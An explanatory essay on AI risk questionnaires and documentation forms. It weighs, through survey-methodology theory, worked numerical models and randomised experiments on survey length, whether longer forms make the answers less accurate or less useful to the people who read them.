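# Do longer AI risk questionnaires produce worse information about the system?

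## What AI risk questionnaires ask and what "worse information" means

An AI risk questionnaire is a fixed set of questions about the risks of an AI system. Either the organisation that built the system (the developer) or the one that puts it to use (the deployer) answers the questions. Some answers are published, while others go only to a customer or regulator. Companies and governments have written many such questionnaires since about 2018, and some have kept getting longer.

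AI risk questionnaires grow with good reason, because nobody has to report a hazard that the form doesn't ask about, and each new incident suggests a question that someone should have asked earlier. But people who answer long forms may get careless, and people who read them may miss the answers that matter. A longer form could cover more hazards and still have these problems, so whether it produces worse information depends largely on what "longer" and "worse" mean.

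### Who answers, who reads and what they decide

The best known of these forms is the model card, a structured document on one AI model that covers its intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it so that people choosing a trained model could see where it works badly. The developer writes the card for readers ranging from software engineers picking a component to policymakers and people affected by the model's outputs. It should mostly inform the decision whether to use the model for a given job. A sample card in the proposal, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender. Among people the program labels as smiling, the share who are not smiling is much higher for older men than for other groups, which would be a reason not to use it on photographs of older men.

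A system card is a developer's report on the testing, risks and safeguards of a released AI system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers tests of the model's abilities, an assessment of misaligned behaviour (roughly, the model acting in ways its developer did not intend) and the company's reasons for releasing it. Outsiders normally read such a card after the developer has made the biggest decision, to release the system. Customers must still decide whether and how to use it, and researchers and officials can check the developer's reasoning.

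System cards began without a common list of questions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now sets a minimum. Developers of frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones, must publish seven basic facts about each new model, and large developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. They can publish these in a system card and have until deployment to do so, so the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the answers before the model is in use.

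An impact assessment is a form that a team completes before deployment, recording whom an AI system could harm and what the team will do about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory under Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making. Each risk answer carries points, up to 169 in total, and the percentage scored determines which of four impact levels the project falls into. If a department's answers on mitigation earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%. The impact level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and how far a human must take part in the decision. The department publishes the final result. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires each assessment to have a named assessing officer, who completes it, and a named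 approving officer.

A company considering an AI product can send the vendor a questionnaire to find out whether the product is secure enough to buy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a standard set of questions from a nonprofit industry body. It matches questions to controls, which are specific safeguards. For example, a control on audit policies comes with a question about whether the vendor reviews those policies every year, and the vendor can add justification and evidence. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists security, compliance, procurement and audit teams among those the underlying framework is relevant to. Vendors can also put a self-assessment on a public registry, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security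 with STAR for AI* promotes as a way to build confidence with customers and regulators. A vendor filling in this form usually wants a sale, which gives it a reason to answer favorably.

Customers often need a vendor's answers to complete their own forms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025) reports that many organisations have trouble getting the information they need for impact assessments from the companies that supply their AI. Some answers on a deployer's form are therefore vague because the supplier didn't provide enough information, and the deployer can't fix them by being more diligent.

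Developers, or public bodies that use AI, fill in government reporting forms for the authorities or the public. One international example grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The European Union's is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, for providers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products. It is part of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tick boxes beside each field show who may see the answer. Companies building on the model get some fields. The EU's AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose, so a provider could complete the whole form without any official reading it. Officials who do read it are deciding whether the provider, or a company that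 built on the model, is obeying the law.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* splits its template by audience, with one plainly worded sheet for the general public and eight more for journalists, researchers and other specialists.

### Three measures of length

Among five of these forms, the longest has almost thirty times as many questions as the shortest. The largest count, 320 questions on 247 controls, is in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026).

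| Form | Publisher | Questions | Length of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, large developers | California | 11 required items | No set length; may sit inside a system card |
| Original model card | Mitchell and colleagues | 22 prompts, plus three headings without prompts | One to two pages |
| Model Documentation Form | European Commission | 36 named fields | About 3,000 words at the recommended lengths |
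| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | 106 (65 on risk, 41 on mitigation) | 20 pages in one published case |
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance | 320 | Depends on the evidence the vendor adds |

An earlier version of Canada's form, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, had 85 questions, 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. The May 2026 version is a quarter longer.

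The number of questions is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is hard to interpret. Designers can lower it by merging questions. A single field of the EU form covers how the provider obtained, selected and annotated its data, generated any synthetic data and acquired rights to data from third parties. Administrative fields raise the number without adding questions about risk. Canada's form, for example, opens with the respondent's name, job title and branch, as the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows.

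The length of the answers depends on how much the respondent writes. Answers to California's eleven items could fit on a few sheets, but the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, according to hugobowne's *Overview*. Much of such a card goes beyond the statute's list. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that handles employment insurance claims takes up 20 pages, though it covers several times as many questions as California's list has items.

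Answering a questionnaire can take hours of work that barely shows in the finished document. The EU form has a field for the energy used to train the model, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. Producing that one number may require metering in several data centres or an estimate from hardware records, though a provider that lacks critical information from its hardware or computing supplier may enter "N/A". Canada's guidance lists ten kinds of information that a team should collect before starting the form, from the demographics of the people affected to the logs the system will keep. Teams must also consult their legal unit, and they complete the form twice, at the start of design and again before launch.

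The number of questions and the hours of work measure the burden on respondents, while the number of pages measures the burden on readers. The first two are therefore the measures to use when looking for respondent fatigue, the decline in care or completeness as a questionnaire goes on. A government that halves the number of questions and lets the answers get longer may help respondents but not readers. Evidence that people tire after a hundred questions is also of little use in judging whether a 200-page system card is too long.

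### Three claims inside the question

"Longer questionnaires produce worse information" could mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

- **Each answer gets less accurate.** To test this, a researcher needs the true answers, and has to compare how often respondents give them on a long form and on a short one.
- **The whole set of answers tells a careful reader less.** "Careful" means a reader with unlimited patience who weighs every answer correctly. The test needs complete sets of answers from long and short forms, along with a record of which deployments turned out to be unsafe.
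- **The actual reader decides worse.** This takes real readers, with the time they really have, making decisions about systems whose safety the researcher knows.

A small example with invented numbers shows how answers can get worse while the set gets better. Suppose half of the deployments that an official reviews are unsafe. A short form has one question bearing on safety, and the answer points the right way 90% of the time. A longer form has three such questions. The respondent tires, so each answer is right only 85% of the time. Every single answer is now less accurate. But an official who reads all three and goes with the majority is right whenever at least two of them are right:

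0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

Over a thousand deployments, the long form would produce about 61 mistakes and the short form 100. The long form would do worse only if the accuracy of each of its answers fell below roughly 80%.

This sum treats the three errors as independent, which is a strong assumption when one person fills in the whole form. If a respondent stops thinking and ticks "yes" all the way down, an extreme case of satisficing (giving an answer that is just good enough to move on), the errors come together. If all three answers are always right or wrong together, they are no more informative than one, and the careful official is back at 85%, below the short form. To show whether the whole set has become less informative, a study therefore has to report both how far accuracy drops with length and whether the errors cluster in the same respondents.

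If the errors are instead independent but a busy official reads only the first answer, the official is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% with the short form. Reading all three answers would give a better result than the short form. Evidence about how much officials read therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about how accurate the answers are.

Hurried readers may not get through long documents. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They point out that technical reports of more than 50 dense pages suit AI researchers but may be inaccessible to everyone else. Some developers have responded with summaries. Anthropic (2026) publishes condensed reports on its models alongside the full system cards, but the company chooses what to include. Its summary for Claude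 Sonnet 5.5 features tests of political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 features election integrity and resistance to misuse and attack. A customer comparing the two models on any of these points has to go back to the full system cards.

### Completeness, accuracy and usefulness

Completeness is the share of questions that received any answer. Accuracy is how closely the answers match the facts, and any gap is measurement error. Usefulness is how much the answers improve a particular reader's decision. A form with every question answered can still be inaccurate and of no use to the reader.

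Canada's instructions tell respondents to answer every question and to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the team gets the least credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it counts ignorance as low risk. For example, a project whose true answers would earn 101 of the 169 risk points (60%) belongs at Level III, "high impact". If the team does not know the answers behind 20 of those points, and the lowest options carry none, the completed form scores 81 points (48%) and wrongly places the project at Level II, which has lighter requirements.

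Answers can also be complete and accurate but of little help. California's seven basic items include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, and the languages and types of output the model supports. A developer can answer all of these truthfully whether the model is safe or dangerous. The answers still help a customer who needs a model that works in Portuguese, because usefulness depends on who is reading and what they have to decide. Some answers don't reach the readers who could use them. The EU form's field on measures to detect bias in training data is marked for the authorities and not for companies building on the model, although those companies might well have the most use for it.

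Most of these schemes do little to ensure accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues conceded at the outset that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. The EU code leaves quality control to the companies that sign it. California goes further and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban targets deception, but the errors caused by longer questionnaires would mostly come from well-meaning people who are tired or ill-informed.

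Studies of AI documentation nonetheless measure completeness far more often than accuracy or usefulness, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers need only the documents to measure completeness, so they can do it on a very large scale. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 model cards. Checking accuracy means rerunning tests on the models or comparing the answers with the developer's internal records, and outsiders seldom have access to either. Measuring usefulness takes even longer, because someone has to record what a reader decided and then wait to see whether the system did harm. That 2024 study also reports a moderate effect of model cards on how often people download a model. This is evidence that documentation changes what people choose, but download counts don't measure whether they chose a safer model.

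## When an extra question adds information and when it removes it

An extra question on a form adds an answer, but it can also change the other answers because the same people have to find time for it. The form as a whole can therefore become more or less informative. Simple theory shows what would have to be true for a longer form to leave even a careful reader knowing less.

### What it takes to answer one question

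In a 1984 paper printed in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau split answering a survey question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant facts, making a judgment if the question calls for one, and reporting an answer. Any of these steps can go wrong. Tourangeau's example is a question about visits to a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before. Others merge two similar visits in memory, remember a visit but can't date it, or leave out one that embarrasses them.

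"Did you test the system for bias before launch?" has the same weak points. The respondent must decide whether an informal check counts as a test, find out what the engineers did, judge whether it was enough, and word an answer that a customer or regulator will read.

Answering a questionnaire takes more steps for a company than for an individual. *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (Willimack and Nichols, 2010) adds four steps to Tourangeau's, drawing on interviews at 30 large American companies about how they fill in Census Bureau forms. The company must have recorded the information, someone must choose who answers, that person must weigh the form against other work, and someone with authority must release the result. Census forms came fifth out of six in the companies' priorities, well below requests from management. A vendor questionnaire that a company must complete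 to make a sale would probably rank higher.

When the companies' records lacked a detail that a form asked for, staff estimated it instead of leaving a blank. Some divided revenue among locations in proportion to payroll, for example, and the Census Bureau did not always know they had done so. A complete form can therefore contain guesses that look the same as recorded figures. The staff were mostly trained accountants working from standardised accounts. AI teams have no equally settled way of recording risks, so they probably have to guess more often.

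Tourangeau's steps describe what a careful respondent does. Jon Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) explains why people cut them short. When a good answer takes a lot of thought, some respondents satisfice, which may mean searching their memory incompletely or with a bias, or not searching it at all. Satisficing is more likely the harder the question is and the less able or motivated the respondent is. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018), Tourangeau credited this account with covering sources of error, above all motivation, that the four-step approach had neglected.

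Length affects Krosnick's three causes indirectly, mainly by wearing down motivation and perhaps by getting the form passed to someone junior who knows less. A bored novice could therefore give more bad answers to five hard questions than a willing expert would give to a hundred easy ones. Krosnick was also writing about questions of opinion, whereas most questions on an AI form have factual answers that someone could look up. The next section covers experiments on whether respondents' answers get worse as a survey goes on.

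An extra question can also change how people understand the questions around it, even if nobody is tired. Tourangeau suggested that grouping related questions helps because each gives context for the rest, but context can also mislead. People who have just answered a question about their marriage may answer a general question about happiness differently, apparently because they assume it excludes their marriage. Similarly, people who have just answered questions about bias and privacy on an AI form could leave both out when they rate "overall risk".

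### A fixed budget of hours

Suppose a team has 40 hours for a questionnaire and needs one hour per question to find the right person and records. With ten questions, searching takes 10 hours and leaves three hours to work on each answer. With thirty, it takes 30 hours and leaves 20 minutes per answer. With forty, it takes all 40 hours and leaves no time to work on the answers.

Whether thirty 20-minute answers give less information than ten three-hour answers depends on how much each hour of work improves an answer. Statisticians measure the quality of an answer by its precision, which is one divided by the error variance (the average squared error). If several questions measure the same thing and their errors are independent, the precision of the correctly weighted average is the sum of the answers' precisions. If every hour of work also adds the same amount of precision, the total depends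 only on the hours of real work, which are 40 − *n* for *n* questions. Every extra question then lowers the total, and the ten-question form is three times as precise as the thirty-question form.

It's more realistic to assume that the first hour on a question teaches the team more than the third. Say that precision grows with the square root of the time spent, so that four times the work doubles it. The total for *n* questions is then

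*n* × √(40/*n* − 1) = √(*n*(40 − *n*))

which is highest at 20 questions, where it equals 20. Ten questions and thirty questions tie at about 17.3. Going from ten to twenty makes the whole set of answers more informative, and going from twenty to thirty undoes the gain.

The hour spent searching for each answer causes this loss. Without it, the total would be √(40*n*), which rises with every added question. Willimack and Nichols similarly concluded from their interviews that the burden of a form depends much more on how easily a company can get at the data than on the form's length. If thirty questions draw on only five sets of records, the team searches for 5 hours and has 70 minutes left for each question. A designer worried about length should therefore count searches before counting questions. The EU form's energy figure, for example, could take longer than a page of questions about a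 model's intended uses, which a product manager may be able to answer from memory.

The 40-hour limit is also an assumption. If a manager grants four more hours for each added question (one for searching and three for work), the longer form takes more staff time but doesn't make the old answers worse. Mandatory forms are more likely to get those extra hours, since the companies in the interviews prioritized them over voluntary ones.

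### Averaging many imperfect answers

The standard argument for long tests in psychology is that random errors cancel when you average enough answers. Psychologists measure this effect by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured.

Suppose true safety has a variance of 1 across deployments, and each answer equals true safety plus a random error with a variance of 4. One question then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging *n* answers divides the error variance by *n*, so reliability becomes 1/(1 + 4/*n*), which is 0.71 with 10 questions and 0.97 with 120. Adding questions of equal quality always raises reliability if length doesn't affect the errors.

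Now let the respondent tire, so that the error variance of every answer is 4(1 + *n*²/900). It has doubled by the time the form has 30 questions, and at 120 it is 17 times what it was at the start. Dividing by *n* as before gives

reliability = 1 / (1 + 4/*n* + 4*n*/900)

As the number of questions *n* increases, the term 4/*n* shrinks because errors cancel, while 4*n*/900 grows because of fatigue. Their sum is smallest at 30 questions, so reliability peaks there. Reliability is the same at 90 questions as at 10.

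If each answer's error variance instead rises linearly with length, as 4(1 + *n*/30), it also doubles at 30 questions, and at 120 it is five times what it would be without fatigue. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 4/*n* + 4/30), which keeps rising as questions are added, toward a ceiling of about 0.88.

| Questions | No fatigue | Error grows in proportion to length | Error grows with the square of length |
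|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 120 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

To show that longer questionnaires produce worse information in this model, a study has to find that the error variance per answer grows faster than the number of questions. Evidence of fatigue alone doesn't establish this.

The numbers and the shape of the fatigue curve here are invented, but a simulation of a related problem produced a similar pattern. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025) varied the number of options on a rating scale. Reliability levelled off as options were added if error stayed constant, but if error rose with the number of options, reliability peaked at four, five or seven options and then declined. The simulation covered the options within one question and also had to assume how error grows, so it can't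 be used to locate the peak for a whole form.

Averaging over more questions removes less error on real forms than it would if the errors were independent, because errors often cluster, as when a respondent ticks "yes" all the way down. If the true score has a variance of 1 and the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.5, reliability can never exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, even with a thousand questions and no fatigue.

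The other is that added questions are often worse than the original ones. Take the ten-question form without fatigue and add ten questions whose answers have nothing to do with safety. In the average of all twenty, the real differences between deployments count for half as much as before, and reliability drops from 0.71 to 0.56. Nobody had to get tired for this to happen. (A later section explains how to measure whether a question separates safe deployments from unsafe ones.)

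### Can readers just ignore the extra answers?

One objection is that a reader who has twenty answers, ten of them useless, doesn't have to average them all. If the extra questions come at the end, the reader can stop after the tenth and be no worse off than with the short form. Economists call this free disposal.

A theorem backs the objection up. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea back through several earlier writers. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected benefit of taking action *j* when the evidence comes out as *k*, multiplied by the chance of that result. Someone who looks at the evidence can pick the best action for each result. Someone who doesn't has to pick one action for all of them.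 And

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

because picking the same action every time is still one of the options open to the person who looks.

For example, suppose an official reviews 100 deployments, of which 30 are unsafe, and counts approving an unsafe one and refusing a safe one as equally bad. With no other information, the best policy is to approve them all, which makes 30 mistakes. A new question whose answer is right 80% of the time flags 24 of the unsafe deployments and 14 of the safe ones. Refusing the flagged deployments cuts the mistakes to 20. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, the question flags 18 unsafe deployments and 28 safe ones. Most of the flagged deployments are then safe, so the official should ignore the answer and make the same 30 mistakes as without the question.

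Survey researchers already do something like this. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, developed a method to find the question at which a person stops paying attention. It looks for the point where the person's answers become harder to predict from the patterns of attentive people, or start repeating a sequence, such as the same option every time. Researchers can then keep the earlier answers and treat the later ones as missing. However, the method is meant for long rating-scale surveys, and it requires many people's answers to the same questions to establish what attentive answers look like. An official with one completed AI form, much of it in free text, doesn't have those other answers for comparison.

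Extra questions don't make a questionnaire less informative if they don't change the earlier answers and the reader knows which answers to ignore. AI risk questionnaires can easily violate both conditions.

Respondents usually see how long a form is before they start. A manager who opens a file of 300 questions can decide to give it to a new employee or to rush through every question. Willimack and Nichols found that companies sometimes assigned a Census form to a new employee as training. Such choices affect the answers to early questions as much as later ones.

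The questions on a form also share the team's effort, as in the 40-hour budget. If a reader discards the last twenty answers of the thirty-question form, the remaining ten still got only 20 minutes each, whereas the short form would have allowed three hours for each. It is also unclear which answers are the "late" ones, because a team may split a form among several departments and do the hardest questions last, wherever they appear on the page.

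Even if extra questions don't make the early answers worse, the reader has to give the poor answers less weight. Suppose that in the reliability model, answer number *i* has an error variance of 4(1 + *i*²/900), however many questions follow. A reader who weights each answer by its precision gets a reliability of 0.85 from 30 questions and 0.91 from 120, so the extra 90 questions help, as Good's theorem implies. A reader who weights all answers equally also gets 0.85 from 30 questions, but only 0.82 from 120.

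The official with 100 deployments can make the same error. If the official treats the 60% question as reliable and refuses every deployment it flags, 40 decisions will be wrong, compared with 30 if the official ignores the question. Forms that add up points with fixed weights build in this error unless someone has checked the weights against outcomes. People who read free-text answers may make it too, and a later section covers experiments on how weak information dilutes strong information.

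Reading takes time too, and Good's theorem holds only "provided that the cost is negligible". *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser who gives information to a decision maker, who must make an effort to process it. The adviser cares only about the quality of the decision, not the reader's effort. With a single issue, giving the reader everything is always best. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes get better decisions by holding some information back, so that the reader pays attention to other aspects. For instance, an official who has to consider both privacy and physical safety might spend the afternoon on a long privacy section and skim the rest. The model assumes a perfectly rational reader, so a longer document can lead even a rational official to a worse decision.

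### Respondents with something to hide

We have assumed so far that the respondent is honest and short of time. Many respondents also want a particular result, such as a sale or a lighter set of requirements, and they will spend their time on the answers that most affect that result.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it can't. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Another example is a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not attention to detail. In the model, any bonus tied to the finishing date leads the builder to put all effort into speed. Because Holmstrom and Milgrom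 assume that the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

They also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for measurable work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value of a little more measurable work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasurable work. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ comes from the worker's costs and is how much unmeasurable work each extra unit of measurable work displaces.

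For an AI team, the measurable work might be writing policies and recording review dates, and the unmeasurable work might be searching for ways the system fails. Suppose an extra hour of paperwork is worth 1, an hour of searching is worth 3, and each hour of paperwork displaces half an hour of searching. The net value of the extra hour of paperwork is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. An official should then give no credit for the paperwork, even though it has some value of its own. Yet each new question that a team can satisfy with a document gives credit for paperwork. For example, the 80% mitigation threshold in Canada's form gives a team at 75% a reason to look for whichever missing safeguard is easiest to document.

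In the same model, extra questions can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewarding one task becomes more worthwhile as the competing tasks get easier to measure. Asking a team for the failures it found, with the test logs attached, makes some of the hidden work visible and could draw effort back to it. Adding questions can therefore improve or distort the team's priorities, and the number of questions doesn't show which.

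Longer questionnaires may also help expose lies, because a liar has to keep more answers consistent. Ten questions give 45 pairs of answers, and thirty give 435. If a false story has an independent 0.2% chance of producing a visible contradiction in each pair, a reader who checks every pair would catch it about 9% of the time with ten questions and 58% with thirty.

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) gives a more careful version. An official wants to accept scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the official asks about each field directly, a liar can notice that every accepted applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two, and can always get through by following that pattern. The official could instead ask about three books, one for each pair of fields, that only people interested in both fields would know. Acceptable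 applicants know either one of the books or all three, so the same liar can't find a pattern linking any one answer to another and gets through only half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are many acceptable kinds of applicant, a well-designed questionnaire can bring a liar's chances close to zero.

Both of those questionnaires have three questions, though, so the protection comes from asking indirectly. A slightly cleverer liar, who can see how two answers determine the third, will always beat the second version. The protection also fails if liars know which sets of answers are acceptable. AI risk questionnaires tend to ask directly ("Do you review your audit policies every year?"), and some have published scoring rules, so anyone can work out which answers lead to the lighter requirements.

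Contradictions are ambiguous evidence. Welz and Alfons treat inconsistent answers as a sign of carelessness, and a form long enough to catch a liar in a contradiction may also lead an honest team to contradict itself. Companies with something to lose can check for inconsistencies before anyone outside sees the form. In Willimack and Nichols's interviews, it was not uncommon for someone senior to review the answers before release and reconcile them with the company's public filings. So a contradiction that reaches the official may well come from an honest team that ran out of time.

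## Randomised experiments on long surveys

Researchers test the effect of length either by moving a question later in a survey of the same length, or by giving one group a longer survey and comparing the answers to the questions both groups got. Moving a question shows whether late answers are worse than early ones. Changing the length also shows whether added questions worsen the answers to the rest, which anyone adding a section to an AI risk questionnaire needs to know. Most of the randomised evidence comes from moving questions, and it makes long forms look worse than the evidence from changing the length does.

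### Moving a question to a later place

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, interviewed 2,715 households in rural Liberia and 2,944 in rural Malawi, for about two and a half hours each time. Every interview opened with household details and farming. Three blocks of questions followed in random order, making six versions of the survey. The questions on assets, for example, came up after 77 minutes on average in one version and after 106 in another.

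For some topics, the interviewer read out a fixed list, such as about 35 foods, and asked about each item. People were 10–19% more likely to report nothing for an item with each extra hour into the interview. For other topics, such as money given to others, people had to name the items themselves, and they listed 26–64% fewer per extra hour. The abstract combines these results as a 10–64% higher chance of skipping a question. A skipped item counts as zero, so reported spending on food fell by 25% per hour. These hourly figures extrapolate somewhat from the data, because the random order moved any one question by only about half an hour.

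Nearly all of these errors are in the same direction, because tired people leave things out and presumably seldom invent a purchase. Unlike the random errors in the previous section's reliability model, they don't cancel out. On a risk form, they would also make the system look safer, because a tired team would list fewer possible harms, such as four instead of seven.

The difference between fixed lists and open questions might also matter for AI risk questionnaires. When asked to "List the harms this system could cause", people have to think of the harms themselves, while a checklist of twenty harms reminds them. But Jeong and colleagues did not randomise the question format, so the topics with fixed lists may have been less prone to fatigue regardless of format.

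It is unclear whether people were tired or were trying to finish the interview sooner. Jeong and colleagues studied this using a phone survey of 30 to 40 minutes, which some of the same households had been answering every two months for over a year. By then people knew which answers saved time, so anyone who wanted a short call would have given those answers from the start. Instead they reported less as the call went on, as in the long interviews, which suggests tiredness. But people also left out things that are hard to forget, such as livestock, which suggests that some of them were deliberately leaving things out to save time.

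Jeong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with mothers in Ethiopia, *Assessing response fatigue in phone surveys* (2021), and found a larger effect for its size. Asking about food 15 minutes later in the call reduced the reported variety of the women's diets by 8–17%.

*Are We Done Yet?* (Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia, 2020) randomised the order of people rather than topics. In rural Ghana, one member of each household described their own work first, then that of the other members in random order. Each later position in the list reduced the number of activities reported for a person by 2.2%. The average reduction was 7.9%, or about one activity in twelve, and closer to one in nine for women and young people. Women and young people tend to come later in household lists, and the reduction was also larger for them than for others at the same position.

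AI forms usually ask about the same things in the same order, so they could have this problem as well. If the questions about effects on children always come near the end, teams may report fewer of those effects, and an official who compares many forms could conclude that children are at little risk. Shuffling the sections would spread the underreporting more evenly across topics but wouldn't reduce the total.

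Not every experiment of this kind finds a loss. Jeong and colleagues report that Laajaj and Macours (2021) shuffled cognitive, non-cognitive and technical questions for farmers in western Kenya and found no effect of survey time.

Galešić and Bošnjak (2009) put blocks of related questions in random order in an online questionnaire, where there was no interviewer to keep people going. Later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform than early ones. This suggests that people took less care as they went on, though they may also have got quicker with practice, and it doesn't prove that any answer was wrong.

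In *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) checked survey answers against respondents' body mass index. In an 18-minute web survey, 732 people rated their diet and exercise on a seven-point scale from "much less than I should" to "much more than I should". About half got these questions roughly 3 minutes into the survey, and the rest after 10. Everyone gave their height and weight near the end. The early ratings explained 25% of the variation in body mass index, and the late ones 17%. The average rating for eating vegetables was also lower in the late group (3.92, compared with 4.63 in the early group), though the questions in between may have caused some of that difference by changing what people had in mind.

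This is a large effect for a delay of seven and a half minutes. Even so, it may not be large enough to make a longer form less informative. In the previous section's model, that happens only if the error variance grows faster than the number of questions. Suppose that half of the variation in the early ratings was real and half was error. If added random error accounts for the whole drop from 25% to 17%, the real share fell to

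0.5 × 17/25 = 0.34

and the error variance rose to 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9 times the real variance, when it had started out equal to it. Meanwhile the questions had moved almost four times as far into the survey. So the error grew more slowly than the length did. This conclusion would flip if more than about 83% of the variation in the early ratings was real, which seems unlikely for single questions about diet. But two points can't show the shape of a curve, and nothing here rules out a much steeper rise after an hour.

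### Making the whole survey longer

Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, varied the length of the questionnaire. In 2021 they invited 4,000 Austrian households to take the European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes, online or on paper. Half got the full 274 questions and were told by letter that the survey would take 50 minutes. The other half got 182 questions and an estimate of 35 minutes. Both groups took about ten minutes longer than estimated.

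The short version got slightly more replies, 38% against 34%. Otherwise it is hard to tell the groups apart:

- Online, 12% of people quit the long version partway and 13% quit the short one.
- Out of 121 questions that everyone got, people skipped 3.4 on average in the long version and 3.2 in the short one.
- A set of 21 questions on personal values came in the last section of both versions. People who had stopped thinking might have ticked the same box throughout, but answers varied about as much in the long version as in the short one.
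- Two statements about gay people that should attract opposite answers did so about equally strongly in both versions.

Hanson and colleagues had no true answers to compare these with, so they measured signs of care rather than accuracy. They also paid people well, giving every household five euros in advance and those who finished a voucher for another 10 or 25 euros. The short version was still long, so if most of the harm happens in the first half hour, both groups would have suffered it. That would reconcile this result with the drop that Peytchev and Peytcheva found after ten minutes.

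The full version also collected more answers, up to 9,200 per hundred invitations compared with 6,900 for the short version. Cutting a third of the questions therefore lost about a quarter of the answers and didn't visibly improve the rest.

Other studies of length find larger effects on whether people take part. Galešić and Bošnjak told people that their survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and 75%, 65% and 62% of them started it, according to Hanson and colleagues. Hanson and colleagues also describe a web experiment by Marcus and colleagues in which 31% of people responded to a version with 91 items and 19% to one with 359. Expected length may matter more than actual length. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) cites several studies in which length made no difference to participation in web surveys when people weren't told about it beforehand. For AI forms, this matters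 mainly when answering is voluntary, as with a public registry. A company required to complete a form can't decline because it looks long, but it can decide how much effort to put in.

People's own views on survey length aren't a reliable guide to answer quality either. In *How long do respondents think online surveys should be?*, Revilla and Höhne (2020) surveyed members of two German online panels. Hanson and colleagues report that the ideal length was 10 to 15 minutes and the maximum 20 to 28. Yet the Austrians who answered the long version spent about an hour on it, and their answers showed no sign of being worse than those to the short version.

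A long form could still do harm by making people less willing to answer the next one, which would matter for rules that require regular updates. *Longer Interviews May Not Affect Subsequent Survey Participation Propensity* (Lynn, 2014) tested this in a large panel survey. People were randomly assigned a longer or shorter first interview, then received a questionnaire to fill in and invitations to later rounds. Lynn found no evidence that the longer interview made them less likely to take part. The experiment measured only participation, so people who had the longer interview may still have answered later questions less carefully.

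People also keep answering fairly well when they repeat the same task many times. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options, such as two political candidates, whose features vary at random. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018) reports that satisficing increased by a detectable but quite limited amount when people recruited online made as many as 30 of these choices. However, the task is the same each time and doesn't require looking anything up. Thirty questions about one set of test results might be similarly harmless for an AI team, but thirty questions that each need a different record would be much more work, for the reasons in the 40-hour example.

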